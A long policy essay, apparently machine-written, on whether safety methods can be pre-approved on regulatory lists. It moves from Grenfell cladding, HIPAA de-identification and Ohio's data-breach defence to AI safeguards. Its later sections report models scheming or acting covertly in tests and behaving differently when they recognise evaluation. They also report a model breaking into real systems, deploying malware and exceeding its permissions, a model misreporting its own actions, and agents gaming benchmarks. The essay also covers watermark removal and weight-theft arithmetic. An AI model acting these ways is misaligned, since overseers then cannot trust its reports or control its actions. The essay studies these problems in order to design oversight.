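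Class 0 was also a poor measure of the danger. Aluminium can protect a plastic core during a small surface test, but a real fire can reach the core through the edges and joints. Panels of this type burned violently in a large-scale test for the government in 2001, but officials did not publish the result or change the guidance. After six people died in a fire at another London block, Lakanal House, in 2009, a coroner asked the government to review the guidance, but it had not finished doing so when Grenfell burned.

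The wording was also unclear. After the fire, the government argued that the plastic core counted as "filler material", which had to be of limited combustibility. Many builders had thought that paragraph applied to insulation and that the panel itself needed only Class 0. A list entry gives little certainty to either its author or its users if they read it differently.

However, better guidance might not have been enough, because manufacturers gave the market misleading evidence. Arconic, which made the panels, withheld test results showing that they performed much worse when folded into the box shape used at Grenfell. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, cited a large-scale test to promote it for tall buildings, but did not reveal that it had added fire-resistant boards to the test wall. Even without those boards, the result would have applied only to the wall tested. The Inquiry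 described the manufacturers' conduct as systematic dishonesty.

The last safeguard was building control, the local council department that checks plans and inspects work. It approved the refurbishment without properly examining the cladding. Elsewhere in England, developers could choose a private inspector, who had a reason to keep them as customers. The Inquiry studied building control at length because public protection depends so heavily on it, and recommended that an independent panel consider whether people with a commercial interest should do this work at all.

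The report recommended an urgent review of the guidance, and a warning in each section that following it will not necessarily satisfy the law. The warning would help to discourage complacency, but it would also make the guidance less useful, because a small builder who cannot rely on it must hire someone who can interpret the regulations.

In February 2025 the government accepted the Inquiry's findings and said it would act on all its recommendations, some only in principle. It had already moved partway from guidance to a firm rule. Since December 2018 it has banned most combustible materials from the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres. The wider revision of the guidance has been slow. According to the UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026), officials had launched a consultation on Approved Document B and planned to publish recommendations for updating it in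 2027, ten years after the fire.

The consultation also covers walls that closely match one already tested. A British standard, BS 9414, helps engineers apply a large-scale test result to a wall that differs from the one tested. The Inquiry wanted the government to make clear that the standard does not replace an assessment by a qualified fire engineer. The Building Safety Regulator's *Review of Approved Document B* proposes to keep more general wording from 2019, which warns that small differences in fixings, joints, dimensions or air gaps may significantly affect performance. An engineer claiming that two walls are equivalent therefore still has to judge which differences matter.

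The National Audit Office reported in November 2024 that repairing dangerous cladding on English residential buildings over 11 metres could cost about £16.6 billion. As in New Zealand, many builders had made the same mistake before anyone corrected the guidance. A widely used list makes this more likely, because an error in the list can lead many of its users to make the same mistake.

### Two ways to anonymise health data

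The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how American hospitals, insurers and their contractors use patients' records. HIPAA's privacy rule no longer applies to data once an organisation has removed enough identifying information. Organisations can meet this standard in two ways.

The first is a safe harbour, under which the organisation removes 18 types of identifier about patients and their relatives, employers and household members. These include names, telephone numbers, all dates more precise than a year, ages over 89, and most geographic information smaller than a state. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that anyone could use the remaining information to identify a person.

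The second is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge analyses the data, concludes that the risk that an expected recipient could identify someone from it is "very small", and documents the reasons. The rule sets no numerical threshold and requires no particular qualification.

| | Safe harbour | Expert determination |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | High: staff can compare the data with a list | Lower: another expert might disagree |
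| Cost of compliance | Low, especially for data in neat columns | A specialist has to study each data set or type of release |
| Useful information lost | Often a lot, such as the date of each treatment | Less, because the expert can keep a detail and blur others |
| Response to new threats | Regulators must amend the list | The expert can consider them straight away |

A hospital that publishes yearly totals of broken hips will probably choose the safe harbour. Researchers who study how an infection spreads from week to week need dates, so they have to use the expert or another legal route to the data. There are few reliable figures on what experts charge.

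The safe harbour was a response to a known attack. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, identified the hospital records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in supposedly anonymous insurance data by matching his birth date, sex and postcode with the public voter list. Organisations that follow HIPAA's list remove the exact birth date and most of the postcode, which makes this kind of matching much harder.

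Early studies suggested that the safe harbour worked. Kathleen Benitez and Bradley Malin (2010) estimated that between 0.01% and 0.25% of a state's population would be unique, and therefore potentially identifiable, in data that met the safe harbour standard. For less restricted data sets that keep dates and postcodes, the range was 10% to 60%. Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky tried to match about 15,000 records that met the standard with commercial data on consumers. They correctly identified two people, or 0.013%.

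Later researchers had more success with other sources of information. In 2018 Sweeney and colleagues compared newspaper stories about accidents and illnesses with hospital data from Maine and Vermont. Even after they edited the data to meet the safe harbour, about 3% of the Maine stories and 11% of the Vermont stories matched a single record. People whose injuries appear in a newspaper are easier to find than most patients, so these percentages are not comparable with 0.013%. But they show that the risk for some people can be much higher than the average.

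New tools have also changed which data can identify a person. In 2019 Christopher Schwarz and colleagues reconstructed faces from head scans of 84 volunteers, and face-recognition software matched 83% of them with the right photograph. The list covers full-face photographs and "comparable images", but it was not written with brain scans in mind. Doctors' notes are another difficulty, since a sentence about a patient's unusual job can identify them without a name or number. Language models will probably make such clues easier to collect.

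The 18 categories have stayed the same since 2002, but the treatment of postcodes depends on current census data. An organisation may keep a postcode's first three digits only if they cover an area with more than 20,000 people. Safe-harbour releases don't have to be renewed, whereas some experts give their determinations an expiry date, a practice that the health department described in its 2012 guidance.

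HIPAA's safe harbour has therefore been a qualified success. It gave thousands of organisations a cheap way to stop the most obvious attack, and the measured risk to an average patient was low. Organisations that found the list too strict could use the expert route instead. Under either route, however, organisations cannot recall data they have already published if someone later finds a better attack.

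### Ohio's defence for cybersecurity programmes

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, gives companies an affirmative defence to tort claims, such as negligence, alleging that inadequate security caused a data breach. To qualify, a company must have created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a framework named in the law. The defence does not cover claims for breach of contract.

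A company can choose among frameworks from bodies such as NIST, the Center for Internet Security and the International Organization for Standardization. A company already subject to certain federal rules, such as HIPAA's security rule, uses those instead. The programme must suit the company's size, resources and the sensitivity of its data. When an organisation revises its framework, companies have one year to conform. The list can therefore stay current without new legislation, but private and federal bodies determine what the defence requires.

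These entries are much broader than a water test or a filter. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, for example, describes outcomes such as managing who can access a system, and lets each company decide how to achieve them. So two competent experts could disagree about whether a programme reasonably conforms, and the law provides no official certificate that would settle the question before a breach.

Ohio's legislators addressed Morse's concern that people treat conduct outside a safe harbour as forbidden. The act states that it does not create a minimum security standard or impose liability on companies that do not follow it.

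Other states have copied the idea with different terms. Utah (2021) and Iowa (2023) also created affirmative defences. Connecticut (2021) only rules out punitive damages, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Texas (2025) also rules out punitive damages, but only for companies with fewer than 250 employees, with lighter requirements for the smallest ones. Tennessee (2024) limits class actions over breaches without requiring companies to follow any framework. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed a bill in 2024, partly because he thought it would reward companies for doing the minimum.

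There is little evidence on whether these laws improved security. No public register shows how many Ohio companies adopted a framework because of the law, and many would have done so anyway to satisfy customers or insurers. Ohio does not require companies to report breaches to its attorney general, so even counting breaches is difficult. The states passed their laws in different years, which could allow a useful comparison, but differences in reporting rules would complicate it.

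Court decisions that apply the defence are also hard to find, and none seems to have established what "reasonably conforms" means. This may be because many breach cases settle, and because claimants can often add contract or consumer-protection claims that the defence does not cover. Defendants may also be reluctant to use the defence, since they would have to disclose their security records and persuade a court that they had followed their own security programme despite the recent breach. The law may still help companies negotiate cheaper settlements, but those are usually confidential.

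### Causes and remedies

The four causes of failure often occur together, but they call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The listed method was never good enough | Class 0 for panels with a plastic core | Test the complete system against the harm before listing it |
| People used a good method outside its scope | Untreated timber in walls that trapped water | Name the systems in which the method works, and make someone confirm the match |
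| Weak checking | Councils that accepted appraisals or certificates at face value | Give checkers the time, skill and independence to refuse |
| The list outlived its evidence | HIPAA's identifiers, as new data and software appeared | Set review dates, and let new attacks trigger an earlier review |

Some cases fit two rows. Class 0 was a bad measure from the start, and the government left it in place even after the 2001 test gave it evidence against the measure. The same is true of NIST's flawed random-number generator. DePuy's metal hip belongs mainly in the first row.

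"Weak checking" also covers two separate failures at Grenfell, where nobody adequately checked either the manufacturers' evidence or the wall itself. A regulator that vets a method thoroughly still has to check whether users install what it vetted.

These cases make lists seem to fail more often than they do, because governments appoint inquiries after something has gone wrong. Even in New Zealand, Hunn and colleagues found that companies that built large numbers of houses to tried and tested standard designs generally avoided the leaks. The code's section on structural strength had detailed solutions and clear criteria, and inspectors found it much easier to apply. In England, most tower block fires never spread beyond the flat where they start, which is the aim of the guidance on fire-resistant walls and doors.

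The successful methods were mostly specific, and people had used them many times in similar conditions. It also helps if failures are easy to see. Zuccollo, Hensen and Yeabsley argue in *Weathertight Buildings and Performance-based Regulation* that performance rules are easier to enforce when officials can observe the results directly. Rot inside a sealed wall can go unnoticed for years, and so can the theft of a medical record. Regulators need to look for such failures deliberately, for example by opening a sample of walls.

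## Which AI safety practices could be put on a list now?

A regulator could already list incident-reporting procedures, some controls against the theft of model weights, and the main techniques for marking AI-generated content. It could list filters on requests and answers only provisionally, in entries that name a particular model. Removing dangerous material from training data is promising, but researchers have tested it too little on large models. For dangerous-capability tests, a regulator could list good testing conditions but not yet a complete test.

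### Five tests for a listable practice

A practice can go on a list only if its outcome can be measured. Content marking meets this condition because anyone can crop and compress 10,000 marked images and count how many a detector still recognises. A duty to do useful safety research does not meet it. Schuett and colleagues found little agreement on which lines of research matter most, so a regulator could measure how much a developer spent on research but not how useful the research was.

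Another company must also be able to carry out the method from its written entry on the list. A rule that two named employees must approve any copy of the weights is easy to write down. Elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full capabilities in a test, is much harder to describe because the best techniques differ between models and the people who know them usually work for the developer.

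A practice on the list should have results that carry over from one model to the next. Encryption meets this criterion because it protects a file whatever the file contains. Probes that read a model's internal activity do not, because each developer has to train and test its own.

A listed practice should address a threat that changes little between the regulator's reviews. A dishonest employee with access to the weights is an old problem that will look much the same in two years. Attacks on chatbot filters change faster, because people can invent and share new techniques within days.

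Finally, someone has to notice a failure and be able to correct it. A developer can replace a filter that runs on its own servers soon after learning of a flaw, but it cannot recall copies of model weights it has published.

A regulator can list a practice that doesn't pass all five tests, but someone must be able to measure it and write it down. If the threat changes quickly, the entry can expire quickly. If results don't carry over to other models, the entry can name the models it covers.

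| Practice | Measurable | Specifiable | Carries over | Slow threat | Failures noticed and corrected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | List individual controls |
| Incident reporting | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | List now |
| Marking content | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | List now, with modest legal effect |
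| Filters on requests and answers | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Provisional entries for named models |
| Filtering training data | Partly | Yes | Unknown | Partly | Not after weights are public | Not yet |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | List testing conditions only |

### Securing model weights

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described 38 ways to attack a developer and steal its model's weights. They also defined five security levels, each based on which attackers a company at that level could probably stop.

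| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND suggested preliminary measures for each level. Its general advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them.

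Some controls are easy to verify, such as the limit Anthropic announced in May 2025 on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights of its most capable models. If the weights fill 1 terabyte and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them, which gives staff time to notice. But the thief could compress the weights first, for example by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. This would cut the time to 25 days, though the model would perform somewhat worse. An entry on the list should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

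A regulator can check such a limit but can't measure how likely a foreign intelligence agency is to get past all of a company's defences, because few agencies will try in any given year and those that succeed may leave no trace. RAND considered security level 5 (SL5) out of reach for companies without government help.

A regulator could therefore list individual controls for SL2 and SL3 now, but it could not yet presume that a company is secure against state attackers. For that, it would need people who know how these attackers work. Schuett and colleagues recommend drawing on national security experts, some of whose knowledge is classified.

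### Incident reporting

Under the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, the deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm. A developer has two days after learning of its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health. A list entry could add a standard form, a contact point, and a procedure for employees to report concerns.

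The best evidence that people will report their own mistakes comes from aviation. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others has received more than a million reports since 1976. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the regulator may still find that the violation occurred. But pilots know when they have flown at the wrong altitude, while an AI developer may never learn what someone did with a model's answer.

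The regulator can measure how quickly incident reports arrive and how complete they are, but not how many incidents go unreported. A developer that files no reports may have safe models, or it may not be looking for incidents. An entry should therefore require developers to look for them, using methods such as regular checks of conversations that the filter almost blocked.

With that addition, incident reporting is the strongest candidate for a list, because the procedure depends little on how a model works and seldom goes out of date. A list would save developers the most work if several governments accepted the same report. California already has a rule for treating some federal reporting requirements as equivalent to its own.

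### The techniques in the EU's marking code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts, is the nearest thing to a list of accepted methods for AI. It names techniques for meeting Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

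| Technique | How it works | Status in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Digitally signed metadata | A label inside the file states that AI made or altered the content, and a signature reveals tampering | Required for formats that can carry it, such as images, video and PDFs |
| Imperceptible watermark | The system hides a pattern in the content itself | Required, except for very short text |
| Fingerprinting or logging | The provider stores a condensed description or record of each output and compares later content with it | Optional, and not sufficient alone |
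| Forensic detection | Software looks for natural traces of AI generation in unmarked content | Optional, because the drafters considered it immature |

The code sets criteria for the signed label without naming a product. IPTC, a standards body for news media, says that only C2PA meets them. C2PA is an open specification for recording where content came from. A list entry that describes a method in general terms can therefore still allow only one technology, though a private monopoly is less likely when that technology is an open specification.

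Most providers must use at least two layers of marking, since no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements. A screenshot discards a metadata label but may preserve a watermark. Signing the label makes it much harder to forge one from a particular company. One layer is enough for free-form text, which has nowhere to store metadata, and for a product that generates content in a closed environment, mainly for instruction, and prevents it from leaving.

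Text is the hardest case. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the system uses a secret key to divide possible next words into "green" and "red" groups and slightly favours the green ones. If half the words are green, ordinary text of *T* tokens contains about *T*/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √*T*/2. Suppose the watermark raises the green share to 60%:

- In 200 tokens, the detector finds 120 green ones instead of 100. Ordinary text would reach that total by chance about once in 350 passages.
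- In 1,000 tokens, it finds 600 instead of 500. The chance of this in ordinary text is less than one in a billion.

A detector that flags one innocent student in 350 would be of little use to a university. The code requires watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 tokens but says they may be less reliable. It lets providers restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and regulators. Detectors for other content must generally be free and open to anyone who may see that content.

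There is good evidence that companies can watermark content on a large scale. Google DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that they had watermarked text in a live experiment with nearly 20 million Gemini responses, without a noticeable loss of quality. Watermarks are much harder to protect against a determined attacker. In 2023 Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark by repeatedly making small random changes and keeping those that preserve quality. The code is therefore more likely to identify ordinary unlabelled content than to stop a professional propagandist.

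### Alternatives to the listed marks, and what signing earns

Providers may replace the listed techniques, possibly with a single one, if they can prove that the alternative is at least as robust, reliable, effective and interoperable. Equivalence is hard to judge because the code sets no maximum error rate and there are no recognised benchmarks yet. Until there are, a provider can rely on its own documented tests, which the authorities may review. Two companies could therefore both claim equivalent performance after testing different images with different alterations.

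The code does specify what those tests must cover. Providers must measure detection on varied content, including content their system did not make, and as far as possible on data they did not use to develop the system. They must also test against ordinary alterations, such as compression, cropping, translation, and printing and scanning, and against deliberate attempts to remove or copy a mark. They have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a public signal in the content that indicates which detector to use.

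Providers that replace a detector must ensure that the new one performs at least as well and still recognises older marks. Recognising older marks matters when a technique is delisted, because content marked with it will continue to circulate.

Signing the code gives a provider a simpler relationship with the authorities. The European Commission says enforcement will focus on whether signatories adhere to the code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate in July 2026. The law firm Reed Smith says this gives the code significantly greater weight.

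However, the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, concludes that signing is not "a safe harbour", because national authorities can still investigate signatories. Signing has a legal effect somewhere between a rebuttable presumption and evidence that a regulator may weigh. It does not protect a company from private lawsuits.

Companies that don't sign the EU's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content must show compliance in another way. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* says they may have to compare their measures with the code's and may receive more requests for information. A voluntary code can therefore become the normal standard even for companies that don't sign it. Those that do sign can't choose individual commitments, but must accept the whole section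 for providers, the whole section for users who publish AI content, or both.

According to the European Commission, the code had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These numbers show that companies value the legal certainty or find the duties affordable, but they don't show that the marks survive on social media.

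Marking belongs on a list now because engineers can specify the techniques, outsiders can test them, and a mistake is rarely catastrophic. The modest legal effect of listing it also fits the strength of the evidence. A stronger presumption should come only after common benchmarks and a maximum error rate are set.

### Filters on requests and answers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented filters of this kind. They suit the provisional listing described earlier because their results are specific to particular models and attackers adapt quickly.

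Schuett and colleagues advise standard-setting bodies to specify an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, and leave the technique to developers. A regulator could follow this advice and still list one filter that meets the objective as an optional method.

### Filtering training data

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights cannot rely on such a filter, but it can remove dangerous information from the training data so that the model does not learn it.

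O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tried to filter out biology that could be relevant to weapons, using a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and trained one model on the unfiltered data for comparison.

The filter first searched the training documents for keywords that a language model had compiled from 24,453 relevant documents. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these keywords, and the filter kept them without further checks. It flagged the rest. The stricter version removed all flagged documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed them during the final phase of training and let nearly half through. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

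O'Brien and colleagues then trained the finished models on biothreat-related text, as an attacker might. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times better than safeguards added after training. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

The attack still took little computation. It used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 1.2 × 10^19 operations here, which one high-end AI chip could do in less than a day. Collecting the text might be harder for an attacker than paying for the computation.

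The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped prevent this. But none of the defences withstood an attack that both trained the model further and supplied it with documents.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to frontier models. Even the unfiltered model answered only about half of a set of four-option biology questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a more encouraging result by Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models, though their largest model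 had only 1.8 billion parameters.

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary language, left many viral genomes or proteins out of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes this safeguard's resistance to tampering as untested. The paper trains protein models of several sizes and measures how much computation it takes to restore the lost ability. A list entry could likewise state the minimum computation needed to undo the filter, which is more informative than a model's low score before anyone has tried to restore the ability.

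Data filtering is specific enough to describe in a list entry, but it isn't ready for even a provisional one. Regulators would need tests on much larger models, with secret questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filter's keywords and the biology questions came from the same research project, so the filter may have suited the test unusually well. A mistake would also be permanent for any model whose weights are already public.

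### Dangerous-capability tests

Dangerous-capability tests show whether a model could help someone do harm. In April 2025 the Virology Capabilities Test paper reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on questions about practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. Results like this can justify stronger safeguards, although a high score doesn't show that an amateur could use the answers to make a virus.

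The score also depends on how hard the testers try. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Better instructions or access to software tools may also raise its success rate. Schuett and colleagues described this field in 2024 as "currently more art than science". Models can also exploit clues in the answers to multiple-choice questions, so O'Brien and colleagues built a subset of their biology test to reduce such shortcuts.

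A complete test on the list would go out of date quickly, either because models reach the top score or because the questions leak into their training data. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which also makes a low score harder to trust. A regulator could instead list testing conditions, such as a minimum number of attempts, access to relevant tools, secret questions, and a version of the model without refusal training. Following these conditions should satisfy only a duty to test, and should not support a presumption that the model is safe, since a well-run test may show that it is unsafe.

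### How nine judgements from 2024 have held up

Schuett and colleagues considered how specific the rules for nine safety practices should be. They asked how well people understood the risk, whether anyone knew which conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty mattered, and whether companies' incentives matched the public interest.

| Practice | Judgement in 2024 | Developments since |
|---|---|---|
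| Policies that link safeguards to a model's capabilities | Fairly abstract | The EU's general-purpose code requires a framework but leaves developers much of the choice of thresholds |
| Capability tests and red-teaming | Fairly abstract | Researchers have built harder tests, but elicitation still varies |
| Reporting information about models and incidents | Quite specific | The EU has a documentation form and deadlines for incident reports |
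| Security | Between abstract and specific | The EU code pairs objectives with measures and allows substitutes |
| Letting outsiders report vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software, less so for AI models | Anthropic has paid outsiders for jailbreaks, but there is no common rule on when to publish them |
| Marking AI-generated content | Fairly specific, though new standards should be somewhat abstract | The marking code names techniques but sets no error rates |
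| Research on AI risks | Fairly abstract | Experts still disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Anthropic has redesigned its filter several times |
| Controlling and auditing training data | Quite abstract | O'Brien and colleagues have published a detailed recipe for one risk |

The judgements about reporting and marking have held up well. The EU's general-purpose code includes a Model Documentation Form, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. Schuett and colleagues suggested that regulators could adapt the C2PA standard for marking, two years before the marking code set criteria that C2PA meets.

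But the general-purpose code is not independent support for the view of Schuett and colleagues, because Markus Anderljung co-wrote their chapter and later helped to write the code. Experience with technical safeguards is more informative. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues mentioned early research suggesting that techniques such as circuit breaking might work better than training a model to refuse. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues found that further training undid safeguards of this kind much sooner than it undid the effects of data filtering. A regulator that had listed circuit breaking for open-weight models in 2024 would soon have had to narrow the entry.

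Their judgement on training data now looks slightly too cautious for biological weapons, because a regulator could at least describe a filtering procedure and the attacks it should resist. For less familiar risks, nobody yet knows which documents to remove.

### No regulator has published such a list for frontier AI

As of November 2026, no regulator appears to have published a list of vetted safety methods for frontier AI. The EU's two codes come closest, but they combine named measures with broad objectives and do not certify particular products or designs.

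There also seems to be no detailed proposal for such a list. The private assessors in California's SB 813 and the outside auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing* would vet developers or their models, but they would not necessarily publish a list of methods that others could adopt.

The marking code contains the beginnings of a list of accepted methods. It encourages signatories to help provide information about technologies that the AI Office and the AI Board have found compliant, "for instance via an EU repository of available recognised standards and technologies". Companies that sell marking and detection tools would be obvious first applicants, because they can already sign the code to show that their products comply.

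## Why are alignment methods hard to certify in advance?

Alignment training is any training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. A developer might reward honest answers, show the model examples of good conduct, or teach it written rules. Unlike a filter, which only blocks some of what a model produces, alignment training is supposed to change how the model behaves. A regulator would care whether the trained model deceives people or exceeds its authority when doing so could cause serious harm.

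Tests before release cannot directly show how a model will behave in serious cases after release. Such cases are rare, so testers have to invent them, and a capable model may notice that they are invented. A model that behaves well only when it expects a check can also give the same answers as an honest one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it relies heavily on security and on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. A regulator would find it hard to presume that a training method works when its developer does not rely on it alone.

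### A trial of training against scheming

In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues published a trial that shows what an application to have a method listed might look like. They worked with OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They tried to reduce scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. They used deliberative alignment, a technique that teaches a model written rules and trains it to reason about them before it acts. The rules prohibited covert action and strategic deception, and required the model to be open with people about its reasoning.

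Researchers cannot easily observe a hidden goal, so they counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, with deliberative alignment and tested them in more than 180 situations that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to have a hidden goal. Deliberative alignment then largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal, but testers could still make it misbehave with further attacks.

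The situations were designed to encourage misbehaviour, so 0.4% is not the rate to expect in ordinary work. That rate is still high for an agent that often encounters such situations.

The researchers also read the models' chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works out what to do. The models often wrote that they were probably being tested. They took covert actions less often when they treated the situation as a test of their alignment than when they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that this evaluation awareness explained part of the improvement.

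Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a model never acts covertly in a test it recognises. Then

measured rate = (1 − *r*) × *u*

where *r* is the share of tests the model recognises and *u* is its rate of covert action when it takes the situation to be real. If *u* is 20% and *r* is 35%, the measured rate is 13%. If training leaves *u* at 20% but raises *r* to 98%, the measured rate drops to 0.4%, although the model would behave no better outside the laboratory. These values are invented to reproduce the published result for o3, and the researchers claim only that recognition may account for some of the fall.

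A reviewer could conclude that the training greatly reduced covert actions in varied tests on two models from one developer. That would support roughly grade 1 of the four grades of evidence described earlier. The reviewer could not tell from these tests how the models act when they believe nobody is checking.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Four incidents at Anthropic suggest that a model's awareness of being evaluated does not always improve its conduct. If so, regulators cannot adjust for that awareness by treating every score as a best case. In the incidents, Claude models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets, and their instructions said they had no internet access. A configuration error had given them access, and they broke into real systems.

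In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic at first believed that the model meant this. It later reran the episode from several points with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

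In the 2025 trial, models behaved better when they thought they were being tested, but Mythos 5 caused real harm while claiming to be in a simulation. A test score could therefore be too favourable or too harsh, so a fixed safety margin would not correct it.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. None of its tests had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real settings.

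Under OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A regulator could require developers to report this recognition rate with every alignment score. But the reported rate would probably be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

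### Evidence from weaker models

A developer has the most evidence about models it has already finished, but it wants certainty about the next one. More capable models can work for longer without supervision, which gives them opportunities to misbehave that earlier models did not have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began to use a model trained for long tasks, it failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of whole tasks before it restored limited use.

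Alignment can also get worse from one version to the next. In early September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the newer model was less honest about which actions it had taken and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the interview. OpenAI found the problem by testing the new model, and a presumption based on GPT-6 Astra's results would have been wrong.

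Developers can reduce this uncertainty by trying a method on small models first. In August 2026 OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. It used the time to gather evidence of alignment from smaller-scale training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A regulator could ask applicants for results at several scales. If the rate of covert actions stays at 0.4% through two tenfold increases in training, the case for a third increase is stronger than if the rate had doubled each time. But a steady trend can break when a model gains a new ability, such as recognising tests that smaller models mistook for real situations.

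### Training to the test

Suppose a list entry required a covert-action rate below 1% on a public benchmark. Every developer would have a reason to train on that benchmark, or on questions like it. The model might learn to be honest, or it might learn which kinds of dishonesty the benchmark detects, and either would lower its measured rate. This is a particular problem for alignment, because the test is meant to find models that only appear honest.

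*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents tried to devise training methods that would raise the scores on several benchmarks at once. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 cases the agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and in ten it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. A developer's staff could be tempted to cheat in similar ways if a method's listing depended on its score.

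Secret tests would help, as they would for the filter. Some alignment measures need more protection, because they may stop working if a developer trains on them at all. If a grader penalises incriminating remarks in a reasoning trace, the model may learn to omit the remarks and misbehave anyway. OpenAI's guidelines therefore state that automated graders should not have access to the model's reasoning, The Indian Express reports. This rule is easy to break by accident, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have discovered that graders had access to the reasoning in some of their training. OpenAI investigated and found little sign of damage, but it expects that enough training of this kind would make reasoning less revealing.

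A list entry for an alignment method should therefore name the measures that developers must keep out of training and require records that let an auditor confirm they did.

### Reasoning that reveals less

OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. The 2025 trial depended on readable reasoning, which showed the researchers that the models suspected they were being tested.

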